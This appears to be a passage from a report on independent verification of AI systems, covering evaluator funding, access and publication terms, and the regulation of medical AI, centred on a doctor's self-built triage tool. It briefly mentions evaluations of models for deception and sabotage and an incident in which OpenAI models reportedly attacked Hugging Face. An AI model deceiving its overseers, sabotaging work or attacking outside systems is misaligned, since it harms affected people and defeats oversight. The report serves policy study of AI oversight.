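An evaluator that raises its own money has less reason to please the companies it tests. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Even a well-funded evaluator depends on the developer for access, and sometimes for computing power. Adan and colleagues describe a safety benchmark by the African research community Masakhane, whose researchers tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI. Researchers in that position may avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody pressures them.

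Kalkar and colleagues looked for better arrangements in other fields, and each one they describe has a gap:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US oversight board for company auditors | Public companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | The fee pays for overseeing auditors, but companies still hire the auditors |
| "Skilled person" reviews ordered by Britain's financial regulator | The firm under review | The firm may be allowed to appoint the reviewer |
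| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about removed posts | Meta, through a trust that it can't revoke | The trust needs further money from Meta to keep going |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers jointly | It needs public money |

One proposal would require companies to pay a fee in advance into a shared pool. An administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators control would choose the evaluator and pay it from the pool. A company could object to the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The evaluator's pay wouldn't depend on whether the results were favourable or how many failures it found. Part of the money would fund repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

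This proposal for a funding pool is fairly close to the Gujarat reform, although evaluators would compete for assignments or take turns rather than be assigned at random. It would need a law to make companies pay, and most of the institutions involved don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in the idea because they work for evaluation organisations that might receive money from the pool. The Gujarat results still give some independent support for separating payment from the choice of evaluator.

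Even if a verifier is paid in a way that protects its independence, the company it checks may still produce the evidence. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and they can't choose their reviewer. But the FDA reviews the results of trials that the companies ran themselves.

### Control of the test cases

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the ones a company has selected. The new pilots at OpenAI only partly allow this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The review starts from OpenAI's choices, although an outsider may well notice gaps in those tests. METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within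 one training run that it has agreed on with OpenAI.

Even full control over a test's design may not be enough to make a verifier independent. In the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, researchers who designed a test but relied on others for computing power, data or access never had more than partial independence. The two projects rated as highly independent controlled both the design and these resources. One was a Ugandan study of speech recognition, which needed only about 20 hours of processor time, paid for by a foundation. The pattern is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

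Independence also depends on who controls the scoring. In the joint test for which Kenya's institute wrote tasks, the lead institutes supplied the scoring tools, and automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute was best placed to notice the mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the tools that made them.

The FrontierMath benchmark shows what can go wrong when a builder pays for a test and can see the questions. Epoch AI, a research group, had mathematicians write several hundred difficult problems and kept them unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians learned of OpenAI's involvement only in December 2024, when the company announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier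 models.

Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have been more open and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement sooner. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI was preparing a smaller set whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

OpenAI had run the December test itself. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The released version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the problems. But outsiders couldn't rule that out. If Epoch AI had withheld the solutions and run the December test itself, there would have been much less to argue about.

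### Access to the system

The access a verifier needs depends on the claim it is checking. To measure how many urgent messages the doctor's tool misses, an outside firm mainly needs to run the version the clinic will use on messages it has chosen itself. To find out how many earlier versions did worse, the firm would also need her records. To check a company's claim that training never rewarded its model for deception, evaluators have to see the training data and partly trained versions of the model.

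AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators should at least be able to ask the model any questions they like, and ideally examine its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to follow up unexpected results, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their findings. Adan and colleagues checked eight evaluations with African evaluators and found that none documented all the conditions. They think few academic evaluations anywhere would.

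Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit relied on the company's word. They describe the first level as the peak of current practice and want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

OpenAI offers its embedded evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's claim that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The limits may prevent Apollo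 from reaching a definite finding. It is also hard to hold Anthropic to its promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues call vague.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a rule that would make withholding information less attractive. Before testing, the verifier writes down what evidence it needs and why. If the company refuses, an arbitrator decides, and if the evidence still doesn't arrive, the verifier can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The hospital committee could adopt the last part immediately by treating "could not assess" as a reason not to approve the tool.

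### Time

Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the company is still developing it or using it internally. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it.

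The embedded pilots start earlier but are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure that leading companies release a new model about every two months, so OpenAI may well replace the models Apollo is studying before Apollo has finished.

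A short contract also weakens independence if the company decides whether to extend it, because evaluators hoping for more work have a reason to please the company, much like the auditors in Gujarat. A fixed term of several years that the company couldn't end early would reduce that incentive.

### Publication

A verifier that can't publish has to rely on the builder to pass on bad news. Soon after the companies made their September promises, they were in dispute with evaluators over what the public would see. Kalkar and colleagues think this dispute already threatens the independence of the embedded evaluations.

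Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports that describe its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

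Those terms are better than a promise of silence, and Apollo considers the right to explain its limits essential. But conversations with staff are a good way to learn what the documents leave out, and OpenAI can keep what Apollo learns from them out of the report unless Apollo finds other proof. Readers would then know something was missing but not how serious it was. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

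Another approach is to let the verifier judge the company's deletions. Anthropic gave METR the full text of a report on the risk that one of its models might sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) assessed the deletions in the published version against four criteria. This check covers only information that the company put in the report and then removed. In another review, METR (2026) found no specific deletions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on internal evidence that Anthropic had only summarised. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence, so readers could at least see which ones they had to take on trust.

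Kalkar and colleagues would give different readers different versions of the verifier's report. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, a business using the system would receive the findings relevant to it, and the public would receive a statement of what the verifier tested, the overall result and its limits. For the doctor's tool, the outside firm can give the committee the full report and remove patients' details from the public version.

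### Assurance laboratories for medical AI

In a 2024 article in *JAMA*, several leaders of the Coalition for Health AI and two federal officials proposed a national network of assurance laboratories that would test health care AI systems for developers and hospitals. The coalition is a nonprofit whose members include hospital systems such as the Mayo Clinic and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google. The network could have helped small hospitals, which rarely have the data or staff to test a commercial product themselves.

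Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected to the likely conflicts of interest. Hospital systems with enough data and expertise to run a laboratory often build AI tools themselves or partner with companies that do, so they would be testing their competitors' products. Large companies could also help write standards that small ones would struggle to meet. The coalition's draft rules for certifying laboratories, published in October 2024, required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest.

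Disclosure helps a buyer decide how much to trust a laboratory, but it doesn't remove the laboratory's interest in the result. A hospital with a competing tool couldn't be a Type A inspection body under ISO/IEC 17020:2026 even if it disclosed the conflict.

By the end of 2025, the national network had not formed, and the Trump administration had distanced itself from the coalition. The coalition was also working with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, on voluntary guidance for using AI. That guidance leaves much of the checking to hospitals, including those that had hoped a laboratory would do it.

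### Objections to outside verification

Outside verification can cost more than a small project can afford. In Gujarat, the fee that made honest work possible was nearly double the usual one, but at the usual fee, more than a quarter of readings falsely showed compliance. Kalkar and colleagues would save money by requiring outside verification only for risky uses. For example, a model might need it when screening job applicants but not when drafting emails. They also suggest a sliding scale of fees. Neither idea fully solves the problem for a free tool that a doctor built in her evenings, because somebody else would have to pay nearly the whole cost.

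Qualified evaluators are scarce, and the science is young. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many doubts about the methods and the field's independence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations combine their expertise through partnerships and subcontracting. Kalkar and colleagues would approve each verifier only for particular kinds of work. They would also slip test cases with known answers into its routine assignments, as some forensic laboratories do. Training enough people will still take years. The shortage should be less severe for a tool like the doctor's, because testing it mostly requires clinicians who can recognise an urgent message and someone who can draw a proper sample.

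Companies also worry about their secrets. This worry is reasonable, but it is better handled by controlling how a verifier sees the evidence than by withholding it. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. An AI company can let a few evaluators read its most sensitive documents on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

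Delay is a stronger objection when a system is useful. If the doctor's tool catches urgent messages that staff would reach too late, patients may be harmed while the committee waits for an outside test. The clinic could reduce that harm by using the tool only to move messages up the queue while nurses still read every one. For systems that change often, Brundage and colleagues recommend occasional thorough reviews, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automatic monitoring in between. A company then wouldn't have to wait for a complete new audit before each release.

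The hardest objection is that a verifier may gradually adopt the builder's point of view. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Kalkar and colleagues warn more generally that evaluators and developers often move in the same circles and have similar ideas about which risks matter. They may then overlook the same things, as the separate teams of programmers did. Financial ties can also form. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned it down.

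Several existing or proposed rules limit financial and employment ties between evaluators and AI companies. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company. AEF-1 also bars individuals from evaluating a company in which they or their close family hold shares. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before people move between companies and auditors, in either direction. Kalkar and colleagues would stop verifiers from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. None of these rules prevents friendships or shared assumptions, and strict versions would exclude many of the few people who can do the work.

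The Gujarat results are somewhat encouraging because the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those firms mostly knew what an honest reading required, whereas an evaluator who shares a company's assumptions may not realise that anything is missing. Backchecks would help find such gaps only if the second team has a different background from the first. For the doctor's tool, that could mean adding an experienced triage nurse and a few patients to a team of doctors and software engineers.

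## Who must test medical AI under current law?

Outside verification is expensive, so few builders will arrange it unless the law requires it, and for medical AI the law mostly doesn't. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, manufacturers test their own products on cases they choose, and for many products an outside body reviews the results. That body can ask for more evidence, but it seldom tests the product itself. Tools that a hospital builds for its own patients usually don't get even this review.

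### How the FDA clears a device

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450. Most were moderate-risk products that went through a route called 510(k). Under 510(k), the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, in intended use, technology and performance in tests.

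Suppose a company has software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. The company names an earlier product that does the same job, explains how the two differ, tests its own software on images it has collected, and sends the FDA the results. The FDA's reviewers can ask questions, request more data or refuse clearance, but they work from the company's file, so they can't see how the software performs on images the company left out.

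Comparing the device with an earlier one doesn't solve this. If both companies tested on clear-cut cases, both might report 95% sensitivity, and the new device would look equivalent even if it did much worse on difficult cases. Running both products on the same images would be fairer, since a biased selection can still rank systems correctly, as the ImageNet experiment showed. But a company may not have its rival's software. In its fiscal 2026 plan, the FDA listed guidance on choosing the earlier device and on using clinical data in these applications as "under construction".

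A low- or moderate-risk device with no earlier product to match takes a separate route called de novo classification. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, backed by clinical evidence. The manufacturer is responsible for the studies on these routes too.

As of June 2026, the FDA didn't appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In March it gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, but that status doesn't permit the company to sell it.

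### Software that the FDA doesn't review

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. They include administrative software, electronic patient records and some decision support for clinicians. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* sets out the four conditions that decision-support software must meet. In plainer words:

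- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

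Software that meets all four conditions can go on sale without any FDA review of its tests.

In January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on these conditions, leaving more software unregulated. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* compares it with the 2022 version, under which software that produced a risk score couldn't qualify. The new version drops that exclusion and gives such software as an example of what the FDA doesn't intend to regulate. The FDA also doesn't intend to regulate software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate. Previously, the software had to offer a list of recommendations.

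In these cases the FDA is using enforcement discretion, which means it chooses not to apply rules that may still cover the product. Greenberg Traurig points out that the FDA didn't say that giving only one recommendation meets the legal condition, and that it could change its policy. A hospital therefore can't take the FDA's inaction as a sign that anyone has checked the product.

A company that sold the doctor's message-sorting tool would probably have to treat it as a medical device. The tool reads text, not images, and advises nurses, but it may not meet the fourth condition. A nurse can read a flagged message and decide whether the flag was right. But if the tool misses an urgent message, the nurse gets no recommendation to review, and the message waits in the queue. Greenberg Traurig also reads the FDA's examples as suggesting that software for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify.

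The doctor may not have to test her tool, because she isn't selling it. The FDA's 2022 policy on device software doesn't treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers when they make software solely for their own practice. In one of its examples, colleagues in a group practice use the software too. If the doctor promoted her tool to doctors elsewhere, she would become a manufacturer. The exception applies less clearly to a hospital system that builds a tool for hundreds of its clinicians. The policy may change, since the FDA put a new draft on its top-priority list for fiscal 2026.

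### The disclosure rule that ends on 28 December 2026

A separate federal rule makes suppliers of electronic health records disclose how they tested their predictive tools, though not for much longer. The rule is part of a voluntary certification programme that hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare schemes. Suppliers have had to comply since 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The rule applies only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, so it never covered a tool like the doctor's.

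For each predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, the supplier must give users 31 pieces of information, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones: who built and paid for the tool, whom it is for, what data it learned from, how the builder validated it, how well it performs and how the supplier will monitor it. One item is who carried out any external testing, so a buyer can find out whether the builder validated its own model, unless the supplier answers that the information isn't available. The rule doesn't require external testing or specify which cases to test on.

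The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the programme, has abolished the model card requirement in a rule known as HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that the aim is to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes 14 and revises seven, but still ends the model card requirement. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, an official review of the rule, gives 28 December 2026 as the date it takes effect, and suppliers must still disclose until then.

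Nonalgorithmic describes ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The National Coordinator, Tom Keane, said certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling".

A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards were mainly useful to the people who buy software and oversee its safety, not to clinicians during care. This seems right, because a purchasing committee needs to read a card only once before deciding, so the number of clicks during care is a poor measure of the card's usefulness. ONC's argument about the FDA is also weaker than it sounds, because many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review.

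Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask again whenever the supplier updates the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

Organisations called notified bodies review medical devices in the EU, which has no equivalent of the FDA for this work. National authorities designate these bodies, and many are private companies. Under the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, the manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays its fees. The polluting plants in Gujarat also chose their own auditors. But the manufacturer can't easily shop around for a lenient notified body, because it can't apply to two at once for the same assessment and has to disclose earlier refusals.

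The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents, including a clinical evaluation in which the manufacturer presents its evidence that the device works. It can demand further tests. For most devices in the lowest class, the manufacturer declares compliance itself. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in a higher class, so a notified body must review it.

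The EU's AI Act will add requirements for AI in medical devices, including that test data be relevant to the system's purpose and sufficiently representative. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the latest amendments, shows that this applies even when the builder trained no model. A company that only wrote a prompt for someone else's language model would therefore seem to need representative test cases too.

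### When a notified body isn't satisfied

Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies more power over testing than the FDA's reviewers have in practice. They can use it in stages:

1. The notified body examines the technical documents. Where it needs to, it gets full access to the data the builder used for training and testing.
2. It can require more evidence or further tests from the builder. If the builder's tests still don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
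3. If every other reasonable method has failed, it can ask for access to the model, including its internal parameters.

The second stage could partly correct a builder's selection of cases, because the notified body would no longer depend on the builder's results. But the body must first be dissatisfied with the builder's tests, and if the doctor's test set left out vague messages, a report on the remaining 200 might look satisfactory. Annex VII also doesn't say where the notified body should find its test cases. If it reran the builder's test set, it would confirm the arithmetic but repeat the selection error. To do better, it would need messages from a hospital that wasn't involved in building the tool.

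The amendments keep these powers for medical devices and make them part of the assessment under device law. They also confirm that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body just because its product contains AI, if device law doesn't already require one.

None of this applies yet, because the requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its last provisions were due to apply by 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements for the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education, start on 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards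 and late national systems for assessing products, which made compliance harder than expected.

The Commission could also narrow the requirements before they take effect. The amendments require it to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit AI Act duties because medical device law already protects people equally well. It may limit the rules on test data and accuracy, among others.

A system that is on the market or in use before the requirements apply to it is also exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A manufacturer that expects trouble with a notified body therefore has a reason to launch in July 2028 instead of September. Tools built on a commercial language model could lose the exemption if a new version of the model counts as a significant design change.

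### Devices that European hospitals make for themselves

Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital make a device for its own use without a notified body. The device must still meet the Regulation's general requirements for safety and performance, so the hospital needs evidence that it works. It also has to meet several other conditions:

- It can't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
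- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It explains in writing why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs as well.
- It keeps documents on the design, performance and purpose of the device, and publishes a declaration that identifies it.
- It reviews its experience of using the device and corrects any problems.

The national authority can ask for information and inspect the hospital. But the hospital runs the tests, picks the cases and decides whether the results are good enough, and it could give all three jobs to the doctor. The rule still makes the hospital, as an institution, responsible for the tool. A doctor who quietly connected a prompt to the clinic's inbox wouldn't meet the conditions, because the tool would have no quality system, documents or declaration.

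The condition about equivalent products may be the hardest for her to meet as companies start to sell message-sorting software. If a product on the market is just as good, the hospital can't rely on the exemption merely because its own tool is cheaper. The Commission proposed revising the whole Regulation in December 2025, so a hospital should check the current wording before relying on any of these conditions.

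The AI Act probably won't add an outside check. It treats a medical device as high-risk only if device law requires a third party to assess it, and a hospital-made device doesn't need that. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and a regulator might decide that sorting urgent messages counts as triage. Even then, the hospital would assess its own system. However, the amended Act would entitle the hospital to a written agreement on what information and technical access the language model's supplier will provide, which the doctor now has no right to.

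### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002, which derive from older EU law. The manufacturer tests the device, and for higher-risk classes a private "approved body" reviews the evidence, much as a notified body does in the EU. These regulations put much software in the lowest class, where the manufacturer declares compliance without outside review. The national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has said it wants to move much of it into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation, including Article 5(5).

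The MHRA's guidance has treated a device that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients as outside the 2002 regulations, because nobody places it on the market. In England, NHS safety standards fill part of the gap by requiring organisations that build or introduce health software to keep a hazard log and write a safety case. A suitably trained clinician must approve the work, but that clinician can work for the same hospital, and the standards don't stop the builder from choosing the test cases.

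These rules are likely to change. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in health care.

### State laws on AI auditors

Several American states have passed laws about outside verifiers of AI, but none requires a hospital to have its own tool tested. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws and their targets.

California passed two laws on AI verifiers and auditors in September 2026. SB 813 lets organisations apply for state recognition as independent verifiers if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't require any builder or user of AI to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 but doesn't regulate the AI tools themselves.

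Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five verifiers to assess AI systems against the state's standards. Taking part is voluntary. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives builders a reason to volunteer, but those who expect to fail will probably stay away.

Illinois's SB 315, from July 2026, is the only one of the four that requires an audit. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced AI models will need a yearly audit by competent outsiders with no financial ties to them. The audits cover catastrophic risks, so even if one examined the company that supplies the doctor's language model, it wouldn't show whether her tool misses messages about chest pain.

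The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would require similar assessments every six months, again only for large developers and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus because hospitals and other users need evidence about a tool in their own setting.

### Should manufacturers keep the job?

Manufacturers know their products best because they have the training data, the records of earlier failures and the engineers who can explain an odd result. Outsiders can struggle without that information. Kalkar and colleagues describe how auditors in Michigan couldn't get complete data about the state's unemployment benefits system because the agency using it depended on an outside developer. The FDA would also need a much larger staff and a huge collection of patient data to test every device itself.

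This is a good argument for having manufacturers do most of the testing but a weaker one for letting them choose all the cases, as with the doctor and the records clerk.

Liability is another reason to leave testing with the manufacturer. A company that tests its own product can't blame a government laboratory when a patient is hurt, so it has a reason to test carefully. Outside verification could weaken that incentive. Connecticut's pilot gives verified companies some help in court, and a draft federal bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. These measures might make it harder for an injured patient to win a case against the company or the verifier.

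But liability works only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the software. When the doctor's tool misses an urgent message, the patient may see only a late reply from a busy clinic. Software that performs slightly worse than its maker reported could harm many people without any of them being able to prove a case.

The EU's delay shows that lawmakers can require outside checks before the people and standards needed to carry them out are in place. But some checks can be done quickly. The Canadian hospital that tested chest X-ray software needed only 410 images to find serious weaknesses. Kalkar and colleagues also accept that a developer's own testing is sometimes enough.

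A recent Medicare pilot shows what a government can learn by checking how companies use medical AI. Six companies used AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance, and their pay depended partly on how much money refusals saved. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not approved. This isn't an error rate, because the software may have been meant to leave some of those cases to people. The public learned of these results only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

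The American debate is now mostly about what happens after a device goes on sale. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Some groups say it does, while others think its existing powers are enough. Monitoring could reveal a poor choice of test cases, but only after patients had relied on the tool.

### The rules compared

| Rules | Who runs the tests | Who picks the cases | Who checks | What escapes |
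|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | The FDA reviews the file | Some decision support; tools that practitioners make for their own practice |
| US health-records disclosure rule, until 28 December 2026 | Builder of the tool | Builder of the tool | Hospitals can read the disclosures | Tools not supplied with certified software |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | A notified body, except for most lowest-class devices | Hospital-made devices that meet Article 5(5) |
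| EU AI Act for medical devices, from 2 August 2028 | Manufacturer, or the notified body if it isn't satisfied | Whoever runs the test | A notified body | Older systems without significant changes; devices that need no notified body |
| EU rule for hospital-made devices | Hospital | Hospital | The national authority can ask for documents and inspect | Review by a notified body |
| Great Britain's device regulations | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | An approved body, for higher classes | Hospital-made devices; outside review of lowest-class software |
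| California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot | An approved verifier, if a builder volunteers | Depends on the verifier's methods | The state approves the verifier | Every builder that doesn't volunteer |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | Large AI developers | Large AI developers | An outside auditor, every year | Hospitals and their tools |

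## What can be done when one hospital or doctor builds, tests and uses the system?

Most hospitals that build AI tools will probably keep testing them in-house, but they can still divide the roles among existing staff. The doctor's hospital, for example, has a records clerk, a quality department and doctors in other clinics.

### How many hospitals build and check their own tools?

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Some kind of AI was in use at 81% of them, and 51% of those, or about four in ten hospitals overall, used at least one tool they had developed themselves. Of the hospitals using predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, 55% had built at least one of those tools themselves, compared with 29% of hospitals using generative AI tools.

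Richwine and colleagues think most of these tools are probably commercial models that the hospital modified, for example by writing a prompt, as the doctor did. The survey may miss tools like hers because it went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, who may not have heard of a prompt that one doctor wrote in her evenings.

The newest figures on local checks come from the 2024 survey. A brief from ASTP, the federal health technology office, reports how many hospitals with predictive AI in their electronic records had checked it:

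| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias (whether a tool treats some groups of patients unfairly) | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Hospitals had become more thorough since 2023, when 63% checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% did so for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models weren't built into the record. Only 47% did all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% did none of them on that many. Of that last group, 28% were already using generative AI.

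According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them, but the published figures don't show who picked the cases or graded the answers. If the doctor tested her tool on 200 messages she chose herself, her hospital could truthfully report that it had checked the tool's accuracy on its own patients.

### Who gains from a good result?

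The doctor treats the patients whose messages her tool sorts, so she has a strong reason to want it to be safe. But she may also hide its failures without meaning to. When the tool misses a message from a patient she is worried about, she notices and phones the patient, but nobody records the miss. After a few months, the tool has a clean record partly because she has been correcting its mistakes.

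The doctor's department head may have paid for the tool and announced it to the hospital's board. In ASTP's brief, 60% of hospitals made department leaders accountable for evaluating predictive AI. The brief has no figure for how many of those leaders had sponsored the tools they were judging, but department heads often secure the funding.

The hospital committee may not be fully independent either. If the tool works, the hospital may not need to hire another triage nurse, and a committee that wants the saving may accept more missed messages. The committee can reduce this temptation by setting the pass mark before anyone presents an estimate of the savings.

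A supplier can create a further conflict. Suppose the company behind the language model offers the doctor free use of it and help with a publication. She would be the company's clinical partner as well as an author of the study that other hospitals rely on. Such overlaps are common in studies of commercial software for eye images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 products; 61% of the studies had an author affiliated with the manufacturer, and 38% were independent of it. Readers need to know about an affiliation, though it doesn't make a result wrong.

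The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends an arrangement from banking called three lines of defence. Front-line staff use the tool, a risk team monitors it, and internal auditors verify the results. A large hospital can probably manage this. In a small clinic, the same doctor may use and monitor the tool, with nobody available to verify the results.

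Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In 74% of hospitals, several people or groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and in a quarter of hospitals, four were. Each may assume that another has looked at the evidence, as happened in the Nimrod safety case.

### Patients and nurses

The tool harms patients when it misses a message and makes work for nurses when it raises a false alarm, but neither group usually has much say in the test. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when developers consult users too late. Family doctors found that filling in CanRisk, an online calculator of breast and ovarian cancer risk, took longer than a typical appointment, which a test of its accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed.

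Si and colleagues distinguish consultation, where people give feedback, from collaboration, where their input systematically shapes decisions, and co-production, where they share control. Co-production is rare and takes a lot of work. Consultation alone can look like a token gesture.

Collaboration on the doctor's tool could take fairly little effort. Two patients and two triage nurses could suggest dangerous messages for a separate hazard set. They could also help set the pass mark, since it determines how many misses the hospital will tolerate. It may be best to meet the patients without their doctors, because a patient may find it hard to criticise a tool in front of the doctor who built it and also treats them. Si and colleagues suggest separate meetings to reduce imbalances of power.

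### Writing down who does what

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University offer a simple way to find overlapping responsibilities as part of their framework for outside assessors. The assessor fills in a grid with how much responsibility each group of people has at each stage of a project. The grid has a row for each of six groups (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) and a column for each of five stages, from deciding what problem to solve to monitoring the finished system. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the answers differ from one system to another.

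The doctor would be the designer, developer, deployer and one of the end-users. This matters most for testing, because the framework makes deployers responsible for validating the system.

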